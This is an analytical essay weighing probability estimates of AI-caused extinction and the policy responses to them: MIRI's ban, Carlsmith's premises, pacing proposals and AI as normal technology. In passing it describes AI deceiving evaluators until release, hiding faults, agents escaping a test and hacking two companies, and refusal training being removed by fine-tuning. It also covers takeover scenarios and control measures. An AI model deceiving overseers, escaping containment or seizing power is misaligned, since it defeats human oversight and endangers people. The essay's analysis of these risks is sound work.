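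So MIRI can reach its figure without being 98 percent sure of each step. But the probability that several claims are all true can't be higher than the probability of the least likely one, no matter how closely they are connected. To get 90 percent overall, MIRI needs at least 90 percent for every step, including the claims that tests on weaker AI won't prepare us for the dangerous kind and that AI can't help enough with alignment. Someone who is only 70 percent sure of one step can be at most 70 percent sure of the whole argument. And because the steps rest on the same assumptions about AI, a single discovery could undermine several of them. For example, a reliable way of reading a system's goals from the numbers that make it up would make it easier both to correct those goals and to test the system safely.

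Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages is valid if each probability is conditional on the earlier stages having happened. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who remembered the top forecasters using the method all the time.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the opposite mistake, in which listing many routes to an event can make it look too likely. MIRI says that a superintelligence could prepare many takeover attempts and would need only one to work. If ten independent plans each had a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 89 percent. But if every plan required the AI to control a factory, and there were a 60 percent chance that it couldn't get one, the chance that any of them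 would succeed could not exceed 40 percent.

### The demand for a moratorium

MIRI wants an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, at least until scientists agree that they can build it without killing everyone. It thinks this could take several generations of researchers. As a first step, it wants governments to create an "off switch" by tracking the specialised chips that AI needs, confining advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites and deciding who could order a shutdown.

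In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares propose making it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also ban research into training AI with fewer chips, because it would make the chip limit easier to evade. If a country built a forbidden data centre, they would have other countries bomb it as a last resort, even if that country threatened nuclear war in return. Astral Codex Ten describes these measures as roughly the usual approach to nuclear arms control.

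The argument supports a worldwide ban more than a national one, because on MIRI's view a superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it. An American ban would not help if a Chinese company went ahead, and neither would the United States building superintelligence first.

Collier reports that more mainstream safety organisations think the chip limits would "tank the global economy". In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, the MIRI researcher replies that eight such chips cost over $200,000, so very few people own that many, and that everyone could keep using existing AI. He is right that nobody would be poorer than they are now. But people would lose whatever growth and medicines better AI would have brought, and that loss could be large if the ban lasted for generations.

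MacAskill opposes making the ban the centre of the effort. He thinks a ban is extremely unlikely, and that halting the leading companies could let others catch up, leaving more competitors if the race later resumed. He would prefer many smaller measures that each reduce the risk a little, including ways to slow AI down at the most dangerous time. He also fears that talk of certain doom makes people give up. He once failed to persuade a potential donor who could have doubled charitable spending on AI safety, because the donor thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI and considered that a dumb idea.

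The reply to MacAskill compares a 10 percent risk to putting your family on a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. That's a good argument against racing to build superintelligence, and it holds even if the risk is far below 90 percent. MIRI's confidence matters more to its rejection of the smaller measures. Better testing, security and regulation would be a serious alternative to a ban if they could cut the risk from 20 percent to 5 percent, but not if they could only cut it from 95 percent to 94 percent. So someone who says that nothing short of a moratorium will do has to believe both that the risk is high and that those measures would barely reduce it.

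Supporting the off switch requires much less certainty than supporting a ban. A person only has to think that governments might one day need to shut down some AI quickly. MIRI recommends the switch even to people who reject a ban, because governments could also use it in smaller emergencies, such as AI systems getting stuck in a loop and slowing down the internet.

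## The case for caution at moderate probabilities

Many people whom opponents call doomers claim only that the chance of AI killing everyone is far too high to accept, not that it will probably happen. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI, and the heads of several leading AI companies, Amodei and Altman among them.

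The statement gives no probability. People who want governments to prevent nuclear war don't usually think such a war will wipe out humanity, so someone who put the risk from AI at 2 percent could have signed as honestly as someone who put it at 90 percent.

### What the figures refer to

In December 2024 Hinton told BBC radio that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years. Earlier that year he had said that his own impression was above 50 percent, but that he gave a lower figure because other people he respected were less worried. Of these estimates, only his own impression would make him a doomer in this report's sense.

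Bengio told Australia's ABC in 2023 that the chance of a catastrophic outcome was about 20 percent, though catastrophic doesn't necessarily mean extinction. In October 2025 he told The Wall Street Journal that even a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe like extinction would be unacceptable. His case for caution would therefore hold even if his estimate were much lower.

One person's estimate can double depending on which outcome it covers. In April 2023 Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent. He gave 46 percent to the broader possibility that humanity would somehow irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

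In September 2025, Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. He didn't define that or give a date, but he probably meant to include outcomes other than extinction. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes* reports that the dangers in his January 2026 essay included AI seizing power, autocratic states using it for repression and individuals making biological weapons. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he complained in that essay that "doomerism" had often used language reminiscent of religion, but wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023.

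By November 2026, Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a set probability of disaster (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He thinks the right choices could make the risks "very small".

A person can agree with this and still have a p(doom), because it can include a guess about what people will choose. Suppose the risk is 2 percent if companies and governments choose well and 40 percent if they don't, and there is a 60 percent chance that they will. The overall risk is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.4, or about 17 percent. If new laws raised the chance of good choices to 90 percent, the risk would fall to about 6 percent. Amodei is right that the first figure is no reason for fatalism, but it is still informative about how much the laws are worth. (Whether anyone can estimate such numbers well enough to use them is a separate dispute.)

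### Carlsmith's six premises

Most of these people have given a number without showing how they reached it, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith showed his reasoning in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The report, written for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI safety, concerns AI systems that can outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. These systems can also make plans and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans.

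Joseph Carlsmith divided the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that look attractive but would seek power | 40% | 21% |
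| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 percent, without giving new figures for the six premises.

Carlsmith's route to catastrophe requires less than MIRI's. It doesn't need a sudden leap in ability or a single AI that rules the world, because many systems could together take power from humans. Humans might also survive, as chimpanzees have survived our taking over the planet. Even so, if his first two premises hold, so that people can build these systems and strongly want to, his estimates imply a risk of only about 10 percent. MIRI's book treats catastrophe as nearly certain under a similar condition, although the superintelligence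 it discusses is more capable than Carlsmith's systems need to be.

The difference comes mostly from the third and fifth premises. On the third, Carlsmith thinks an AI probably needs to behave well only in the situations it will actually meet, not in every imaginable one, and developers can restrict those situations. He thinks that training hard against visible attempts to gain power might help a lot. An AI could pretend to be safe until it was released, but he considers this a fairly specific behaviour that people will be looking for.

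On the fifth, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused, far short of everyone losing power. Governments might respond to such a disaster with bans that had seemed impossible before, much as nuclear accidents led several countries to build fewer reactors.

But like MIRI, Carlsmith warns against relying on early disasters to save us, because developers may only teach an AI to hide its faults, and cleverer systems will get caught less often. Some developers may also carry on anyway, for profit or because they think the risk is lower. He cites climate change as a precedent, since scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and the problem was still getting worse when he wrote.

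### How far the answer moves

Small changes to the inputs change the result a lot. Raising the probability of each of the first five premises by 10 percentage points gives 12 percent, and lowering each by 10 points gives 1.8 percent, a nearly sevenfold difference. Few people could say whether they were 40 or 50 percent sure of something like the third premise, but errors of that size matter this much if they all go in the same direction. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave results from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. He admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

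Some of the inputs are also out of date. Companies now compete fiercely to build AI agents that make and carry out plans, so someone might raise the probability of each of the first two premises to 95 percent. With the other probabilities unchanged, the result would be 8.9 percent. That is close to Carlsmith's later estimate, and it doesn't require more pessimism about whether people can control AI.

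### Does multiplying make the risk look too small?

Yudkowsky's objection to multiplying stages applies to this calculation too. If Carlsmith had added three premises that were certain to be true but had cautiously given each a 90 percent probability, his estimate would have fallen from 5.1 percent to 3.7 percent for no reason.

Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, makes the same complaint about a lower estimate. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed MIRI's book and put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6 percent. He gave a 10 percent chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence, 70 percent that ordinary training makes it safe, 70 percent that better methods work if ordinary training doesn't, 60 percent that people see a near miss and shut the AI down, and 20 percent that it couldn't defeat humanity anyway. The chance that all five protections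 fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6 percent. He called this risk "totally fucking insane" and thought the world should do far more about it.

Harms thinks the blogger hasn't adjusted his estimates enough at each stage. If ordinary training had failed, that would be evidence that alignment is hard, so the better methods would also be less likely to work. Cutting their chance of success from 70 to 40 percent doubles the total risk to 5.2 percent. Harms also warns against giving a stage a cautious-sounding number because one knows little about it, since this can exaggerate a risk as well as shrink it. For example, someone who assumed a 99 percent chance of surviving AI in each of the next 100 years would conclude that AI was 63 percent likely to kill everyone.

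The blogger replies that he did assume at each stage that the earlier protections had failed, and that people also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying at all. A 1974 passage by Daniel Kahneman, quoted on the decision-making website Farnam Street, supports the second point. It reports that people tend to overestimate the probability that several things will all happen, because they start from the probability of one step and don't adjust far enough. If seven steps each have a 90 percent chance of success, the chance that all seven succeed is only 48 percent, though together they feel fairly safe.

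The bias Kahneman described affects people who hear a plausible story about AI and guess the probability of the whole thing. Writing out the steps helps to correct it, but people who have done so can then fall into the bias Yudkowsky described when they estimate the probability of each step.

The probabilities for particular premises may also be too high. The philosopher David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to mathematical results that supposedly support the claim that AIs with many different goals would seek power. If he is right, those theorems are a poor reason to raise the probability of the third or fourth premise, though someone might still believe either premise on other evidence. Carlsmith worried more generally that his estimates might be too high, because his story describes one very specific way for the future to go, and such stories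 usually turn out wrong. He also worried because most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who were already concerned about AI.

Carlsmith anticipated the objection to multiplying the premises' probabilities. He agreed that it can mislead, but said that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. As a check, he redid the argument with three premises, and also reworked it to estimate the chance that things go well. Each version implied about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. Their agreement is weak support for the estimate, because he had tried to make them agree, and he conceded that the exercise probably didn't do much to remove his biases. He also accepted that catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, so the product is a minimum. He would have added a percentage point or two for that.

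The number of stages doesn't explain most of his disagreement with MIRI. Even if the other four premises were certain, the two at 40 percent would limit the total to 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. To reach 90 percent, someone would have to disagree with him about whether safe systems are much harder to build and whether people would regain control after a trillion-dollar disaster. Combining the probabilities better wouldn't be enough.

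### Danger without a rogue machine

Carlsmith's estimate leaves out people who use AI to do terrible things on purpose. Bentham's Bulldog put the risk of doom from misuse at 8 percent, three times his figure for misaligned AI. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a physicist at the Astera Institute, says he thinks concentrating on AI that escapes control has misled both sides. He argues that the basic danger is the power artificial superintelligence (ASI) would confer, whether humans or machines used it.

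His example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. Such people exist. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s and tried several times to attack people with chemical and biological weapons. It killed dozens, but the police found enough of the nerve gas sarin to kill millions. Its members intended mass killing but lacked the competence, which a superintelligence could supply.

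Nielsen argues that even if developers train their AI to refuse harmful requests, others can remove that training. He cites 2023 work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model and made it far more helpful for producing pandemic viruses. Armies and some researchers will also want systems that don't refuse. And a deep understanding of biology can't be useful only for medicine, just as quantum mechanics led to both modern electronics and nuclear weapons.

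A simple calculation illustrates Nielsen's worry. Suppose there is a cheap way to kill most of humanity, and each group that knows it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it in any year. If ten groups know it, the chance that at least one uses it within five years is about 0.5 percent. If a thousand groups know it, the chance is about 39 percent. In both cases the AI always obeys its user, so aligning it better with its user wouldn't help.

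Nielsen concludes from this that alignment research reduces one danger but brings the other closer, because making AI obedient also makes it easier to sell. He would rather more people worked on protections that no customer pays for, and he mentions d/acc as one attempt at this.

This argument depends on whether such a "recipe for ruin" exists and is cheap. Nielsen says that none is known. His candidates include mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from reversed molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. Several scientists publicly gave up their work towards creating them in 2024. Nielsen admits that an acquaintance he greatly respects finds the idea extremely unlikely, and that neither can prove the other wrong. Defenders would also have superintelligence, and humanity has usually dealt with new dangers as they appeared. Nielsen accepts that this approach will keep working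 for a while, but doubts that institutions can keep up if abilities jump.

His conclusion about alignment is also too sweeping. Alignment may not be enough to prevent misuse, but much of the defence against misuse would need it. An AI company that can't control its systems can't make them refuse a cultist's requests or trust them to design vaccines.

### Pacing instead of stopping

People with moderate estimates usually ask for something milder than a moratorium. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The tools are for slowing AI if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than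 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

The letter therefore calls for the ability to slow AI development, but not for a slowdown yet. Like MIRI's off switch, it can appeal to people who don't expect disaster, which helps explain who signed. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the 1,324 signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In a message that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI itself endorsed the aim but placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future".

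A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against its new abilities.

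In September, Amodei (2026) called for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage had they been more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

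He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked, with help from governments where the law would otherwise get in the way.
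- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Companies would keep training new models but take longer to make each one safe. MIRI and Sanders, by contrast, want work towards superintelligence to stop. In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might reach superintelligence first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he would keep advanced chips from China while the others slowed down. In November he also proposed legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

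Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the AI of the time was too simple for researchers to learn much about dangerous AI from it. Today's systems deceive and cheat, so researchers have something to study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His proposal depends mainly on that belief. Suppose AI reaches a dangerous level in two years and alignment needs three years of work, so one extra year is enough. If alignment needs thirty years, as MIRI might say, an extra year does almost nothing, and if it needs only one, no slowdown is necessary. Amodei's confidence that the problem is moderately hard isn't based on a demonstrated solution.

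In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts that careful work can make AI safe but doesn't argue for it. He also thinks that Anthropic's efforts to lead by example encourage other companies to race as well, and that its safety standards are woefully inadequate even if everyone copies them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a slowdown that binds every company, since it would protect Anthropic's place near the front. That doesn't make Amodei wrong, but it is a good reason to want independent evaluators.

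Pacing would help with Nielsen's problem only if people outside the AI companies used the time. A year of alignment research would not make the cultist's virus harder to produce, but a year spent screening orders for synthetic DNA might, and improving the air in buildings might limit the virus's spread.

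## Critics who reject both camps

Accelerationists and doomers both expect AI to become powerful enough to remake the world quickly, and they disagree mainly about whether people would like the result or survive it. Some critics think this shared expectation is wrong. Others object to where both camps got their ideas, or to their neglect of present harms.

### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan (not the Prakash Narayanan who puts the chance of doom at zero) and Sayash Kapoor set out the most developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI normal because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs, and they expect it to change society over decades. They don't mean that it is unimportant, since they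 also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

They expect slow change because a new capability has to go through several stages before it affects many people. *Invention* produces a new method, such as the large language model. *Innovation* turns the method into products. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is its spread through society, which may require new laws and different kinds of organisation. Faster invention doesn't necessarily speed up the other stages.

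Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

They expect change to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The AI AlphaZero became better at chess than any human within hours because it could play against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe. A tool can also do well in tests and then fail in use. Once hospitals started using the company Epic's program for predicting sepsis, it missed two thirds of cases. Its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

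Counting users can make diffusion look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but workers used it during only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. Even at the top of that range, making those hours 25 percent more productive would raise overall productivity by less than 1 percent.

This is good evidence about the economy, and it agrees with what Jones says about weak links. Silicon Valley has also predicted progress too early before. In the interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Mounk recalls someone now famous in the industry pointing at a green field in 2017 and saying that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. But AI might spread faster than earlier technologies did, because it can write software and train staff, whereas electricity couldn't help redesign the factories, and because a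 new company built around AI would have no old habits to change.

### Limiting power instead of fixing goals

MIRI assumes that a sufficiently capable AI will gain power, so the outcome depends on its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would let AI become more capable but stop it from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Similarly, a bank doesn't need to know whether a clerk is honest if he can't move large sums without a second signature. Their methods include giving a system access only to what its task requires, monitoring it, and installing circuit breakers that halt it when something goes wrong.

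They also doubt that AI will become much more capable than people who use AI. They accept that machines beat us at chess, where speed counts for a lot, but they think few real tasks are like that. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. (Getting people to give to charity wouldn't count, because people often do that willingly.)

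Scott Alexander replied that humans evolved on the savannah, where evolution didn't select for the best possible forecasts, so there is no reason to think we have reached the limit of forecasting ability. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that human ability comes from tools and training rather than biology. They think a good team with fairly simple tools can extract nearly all the useful information in the data.

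The prediction is testable as long as the tools stay simple. A team allowed to use the best AI available can always match that AI by copying its answers, but people who copy every answer have little control.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the ordinary way of adopting technology would catch most bad behaviour. If a robot sent to buy paperclips stole them, its owner would switch it off long before anyone let it run a factory. This works for faults an AI doesn't hide, but not for an AI that behaves well until it can seize power. They call such deception an engineering problem, since developers can look inside a system and use other AI to check it. They may be right, but MIRI disputes whether those checks would work, and calling the problem engineering doesn't show that they would.

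These critics also hold that risks come from deploying AI, not from developing it. The agents that hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026 are a counterexample, because OpenAI was only testing them. But the incident does support the critics' advice about limiting access, because the agents' goals would have mattered less if security around the test had been tighter.

### Resilience and its limits

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on *resilience*, the ability of a society to absorb a shock and keep working. They contrast this with *nonproliferation*, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that making a model refuse harmful requests isn't enough, because the same persuasive email could be marketing or part of a fraud, and the model often can't distinguish the two. Spam filters and secure browsers protect people from the fraud whoever wrote the email.

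They think nonproliferation would also create single points of failure. If a few companies supplied AI to everyone, a flaw in one model would affect all the products built on it, much as worms spread in the 2000s through computers that all ran Windows.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their view of the economy but not of safety. He thinks AI can produce dangers that surprise even its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary regulation. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), acknowledges that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of changing an organisation. Slow diffusion therefore doesn't protect against misuse. Their case for safety depends instead on whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do.

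In computer security, tools that attackers could use have often helped defenders more. Programs that search for software flaws have been far better than unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines for a time in the early internet. Websites recovered from those attacks, but Nielsen's cultist might need to succeed only once, so the record of computer security is less comforting about biological viruses. To guard against those, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

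They also argue that nuclear nonproliferation was enforceable only because weapons need enriched uranium, and that AI has no such physical bottleneck. This goes too far, since the most advanced systems need huge numbers of specialised chips, which is why MIRI wants to track them. Their better argument is that openly available models are only months behind the leading ones, so restrictions gain little time. As they accept, a few months could still be valuable if defenders used them well.

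Building resilience would require legislatures to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and schools, hospitals and power companies to fix their systems. Narayanan and Kapoor say the US government is bad at this kind of work and has done little of it. Anyone who relies on resilience instead of restrictions therefore has to expect governments to get better at it in time.

The Substack writer oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that *AI as Normal Technology* is probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. But she says gradual effects don't show that AI is like earlier technologies, because the effects may be gradual only at first. She thinks the paper's policies may be right for the opposite reason, because if AI is abnormally dangerous, it is especially important not to slow down defence.

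### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think the two camps are much closer than they appear. They argue that both belong to a family of ideologies they call TESCREAL, for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism is an early form of transhumanism, singularitarians expect an intelligence explosion, cosmists look forward to spreading through space, and Rationalism is the movement around LessWrong. Longtermists think improving the far future is one of the most important things people can do now.

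In Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres calls the quarrel between e/acc and longtermism a "family dispute". On a map of ideologies five feet wide, Torres would place the two about an inch apart, and both about three feet from the people who study AI's current harms.

Torres has good evidence for a shared vision. Verdon wants civilisation to spread beyond Earth and use ever more energy. MacAskill has written that if future people are sufficiently well off, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good. Both men fear stagnation. Nick Bostrom, a leading longtermist philosopher, would consider it a catastrophe if unconscious machines replaced us, but not necessarily if conscious ones did, and Verdon also wants to spread consciousness to the stars. Torres points out that most transhumanists share Verdon's indifference to biology, too.

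Gebru and Torres also trace this family to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s and was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. They see the hope of building a superior successor to humanity as a continuation of the eugenic project.

These links are real, but we can't tell from them whether AI is dangerous. Ronald Fisher, whose theorem Verdon misapplies, was an enthusiastic eugenicist, but his theorem is still correct. Likewise, whether a claim about neural networks is true depends on how they behave, even if the first people to make it had repellent opinions.

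A claim's history matters more when people believe it on someone else's word. If fifty researchers all took their worries from the same few books, their agreement should count more like one opinion than fifty. Carlsmith had a similar concern about his own estimate. The history may also help explain why people in both camps care so much about populating galaxies, an aim most voters have never been asked about.

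But a person can fear extinction without sharing that aim. Someone who only wants her grandchildren to live has enough reason to care whether MIRI is right. The camps also differ even if both hope to expand into space, since one part of the ideological family Torres describes wants to ban superintelligence and another wants to build it as soon as possible. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that Gebru and Torres themselves acknowledge uncertainty about how far AI developers endorse these ideologies.

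### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Molly White, who writes critically about the technology industry, agrees with Torres that the camps have a lot in common. In *Effective obfuscation* (Citation Needed, 2023), she complains that both assume an all-powerful AI is imminent. She argues that this draws attention away from the badly paid workers behind AI systems, biased algorithms and the erosion of artists' rights, which suits the companies responsible.

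Critics made the same complaint about the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. More than 30,000 people signed it, but Bristow and colleagues report that researchers who study AI's social harms criticised it for putting speculative risks ahead of existing ones.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the charge in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in *PNAS* in 2025. They showed participants news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, and asked about their concerns. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

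This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry and that extinction uses it up, but it is less informative about institutions. A newspaper has one front page, a committee can hold only so many hearings, and a foundation has a limited budget. White could be right about those even if readers can worry about two things at once. To find out, researchers would have to track hearings, articles and grants over several years and see whether those on present harms fell when those on extinction rose.

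Even if talk of extinction were proven to distract from present harms, the risk of extinction would be no less real. If the risk is high, it deserves attention that would otherwise go elsewhere, and people who worry about it compare working only on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. White has to believe that the risk is small, or at least too speculative to compete for attention with harms that are certain.

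Narayanan and Kapoor also take present harms seriously, because they expect inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power to matter more than catastrophes if AI is normal technology. According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work, Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic measures doesn't extend to laws on current harms such as deepfakes. An accelerationist who quotes them against all regulation is therefore misusing their argument.

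### The critics' own forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor describe "AI is normal technology" as partly a prediction, so it needs the same examination as the other predictions. They don't give it a probability, because they think such estimates are too poorly grounded to guide policy, but they call it their median outcome.

We can learn little about the risk of rare disasters from a median outcome. The median outcome for a house this year is no fire, but people still buy insurance. Someone 70 percent confident that AI will stay normal could truthfully call that her median outcome and still need to plan for a 30 percent chance of something else.

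In their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis "a very weak claim", almost a tautology. That description fits the claim that AI must be put to use before it can transform an economy, but not the claims that the transformation will take decades and that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard. They also write that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale, which would be unusual for a very weak claim.

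They have become more cautious about the possibility that AI will improve itself. In 2025 they wrote that their framework would hold even then, because better design can't remove obstacles in the outside world, though they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) was defending the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He still thinks nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

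That condition makes the framework much easier to accept, but it also makes the disagreement with the doomers less direct. MIRI could agree that AI will behave like other technologies until somebody builds a superintelligence. They would still disagree about how likely that discontinuity is. An August 2026 essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* gives early evidence, from two case studies, that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will study the prospects for self-improvement, among other things.

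Their recommendations need different amounts of confidence. They point out that better security, protection for whistleblowers and early warning systems would help whether or not AI stays normal. But they also favour releasing powerful models openly, which they accept could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model once copies are public. Anyone who supports open release therefore has to be fairly confident about what the model, and anything others build from it, will be able to do.

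### More than two sides

Treating the critics as a third camp still oversimplifies the debate. In 2025 Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev compared manifestos by accelerationists, by people worried about extinction and by scholars critical of AI. They found that the three groups differ in how they see the future, present society, technology and people's power to influence events, and they warn that each group's account could narrow the options that governments consider. However, people state their views most starkly in manifestos, so the comparison is better evidence of how the groups present themselves than of what their members think or what lawmakers do.

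Bristow and colleagues look at a different pair of stereotypes, the researcher who cares about AI's social harms and the researcher who cares about keeping advanced AI under control. They find that people disagree on many questions in ways that don't match this division, including how soon AI will be able to do most jobs, whether intelligence can be measured, whether AI companies have too much power and whether open models are dangerous. Someone's answer to one of these questions may help predict their answers to the others, but not reliably.

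Critics of accelerationism and doomerism combine positions in different ways. Thompson expects AI to have ordinary economic effects but unusual dangers. Buterin wants faster vaccine development and, if necessary, far less computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor like open models, as Verdon does, but want more regulation than he does. They warn that mixing their view with the view in *AI 2027* can produce an inconsistent "hodgepodge", but they also say it is coherent to accept their economic arguments without accepting their safety arguments, as Thompson does.

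Bristow and colleagues worry that people who sort themselves into camps will stop admitting when the other side is right. They recommend joint work and "surprising validators", people who openly agree with an opponent about something. By September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor were working with the *AI 2027* team on a joint statement of their points of agreement.

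## Whether AI extinction can be given a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor put no probability on their own forecast that AI will stay normal, and they want governments to disregard the probabilities that other people put on extinction. They call such figures "feelings dressed up as numbers" in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to using these forecasts in public policy, but don't mind if researchers or companies make them. A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation they could accept, and someone who would lose money under a ban on open AI models can fairly ask where a 10 percent estimate came from.

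### Where a probability could come from

Most risk estimates are inductive, meaning people base them on past cases. A car insurer, for example, looks at the accidents of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor think the insurer's estimate might change by about 20 percent if it used different records, which is accurate enough to run a business. No such records exist for extinction by AI. Researchers have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people instead, but Narayanan and Kapoor say these provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

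Humans have driven many less intelligent species extinct, which is at least some evidence that differences in intelligence matter. But the probability someone gives to AI causing human extinction depends largely on their choice of reference class, and no data can settle which class is right. Someone who classes AI with species that displaced others will get a high probability, while Andreessen, who classes it with technologies that people feared needlessly, gets one close to zero.

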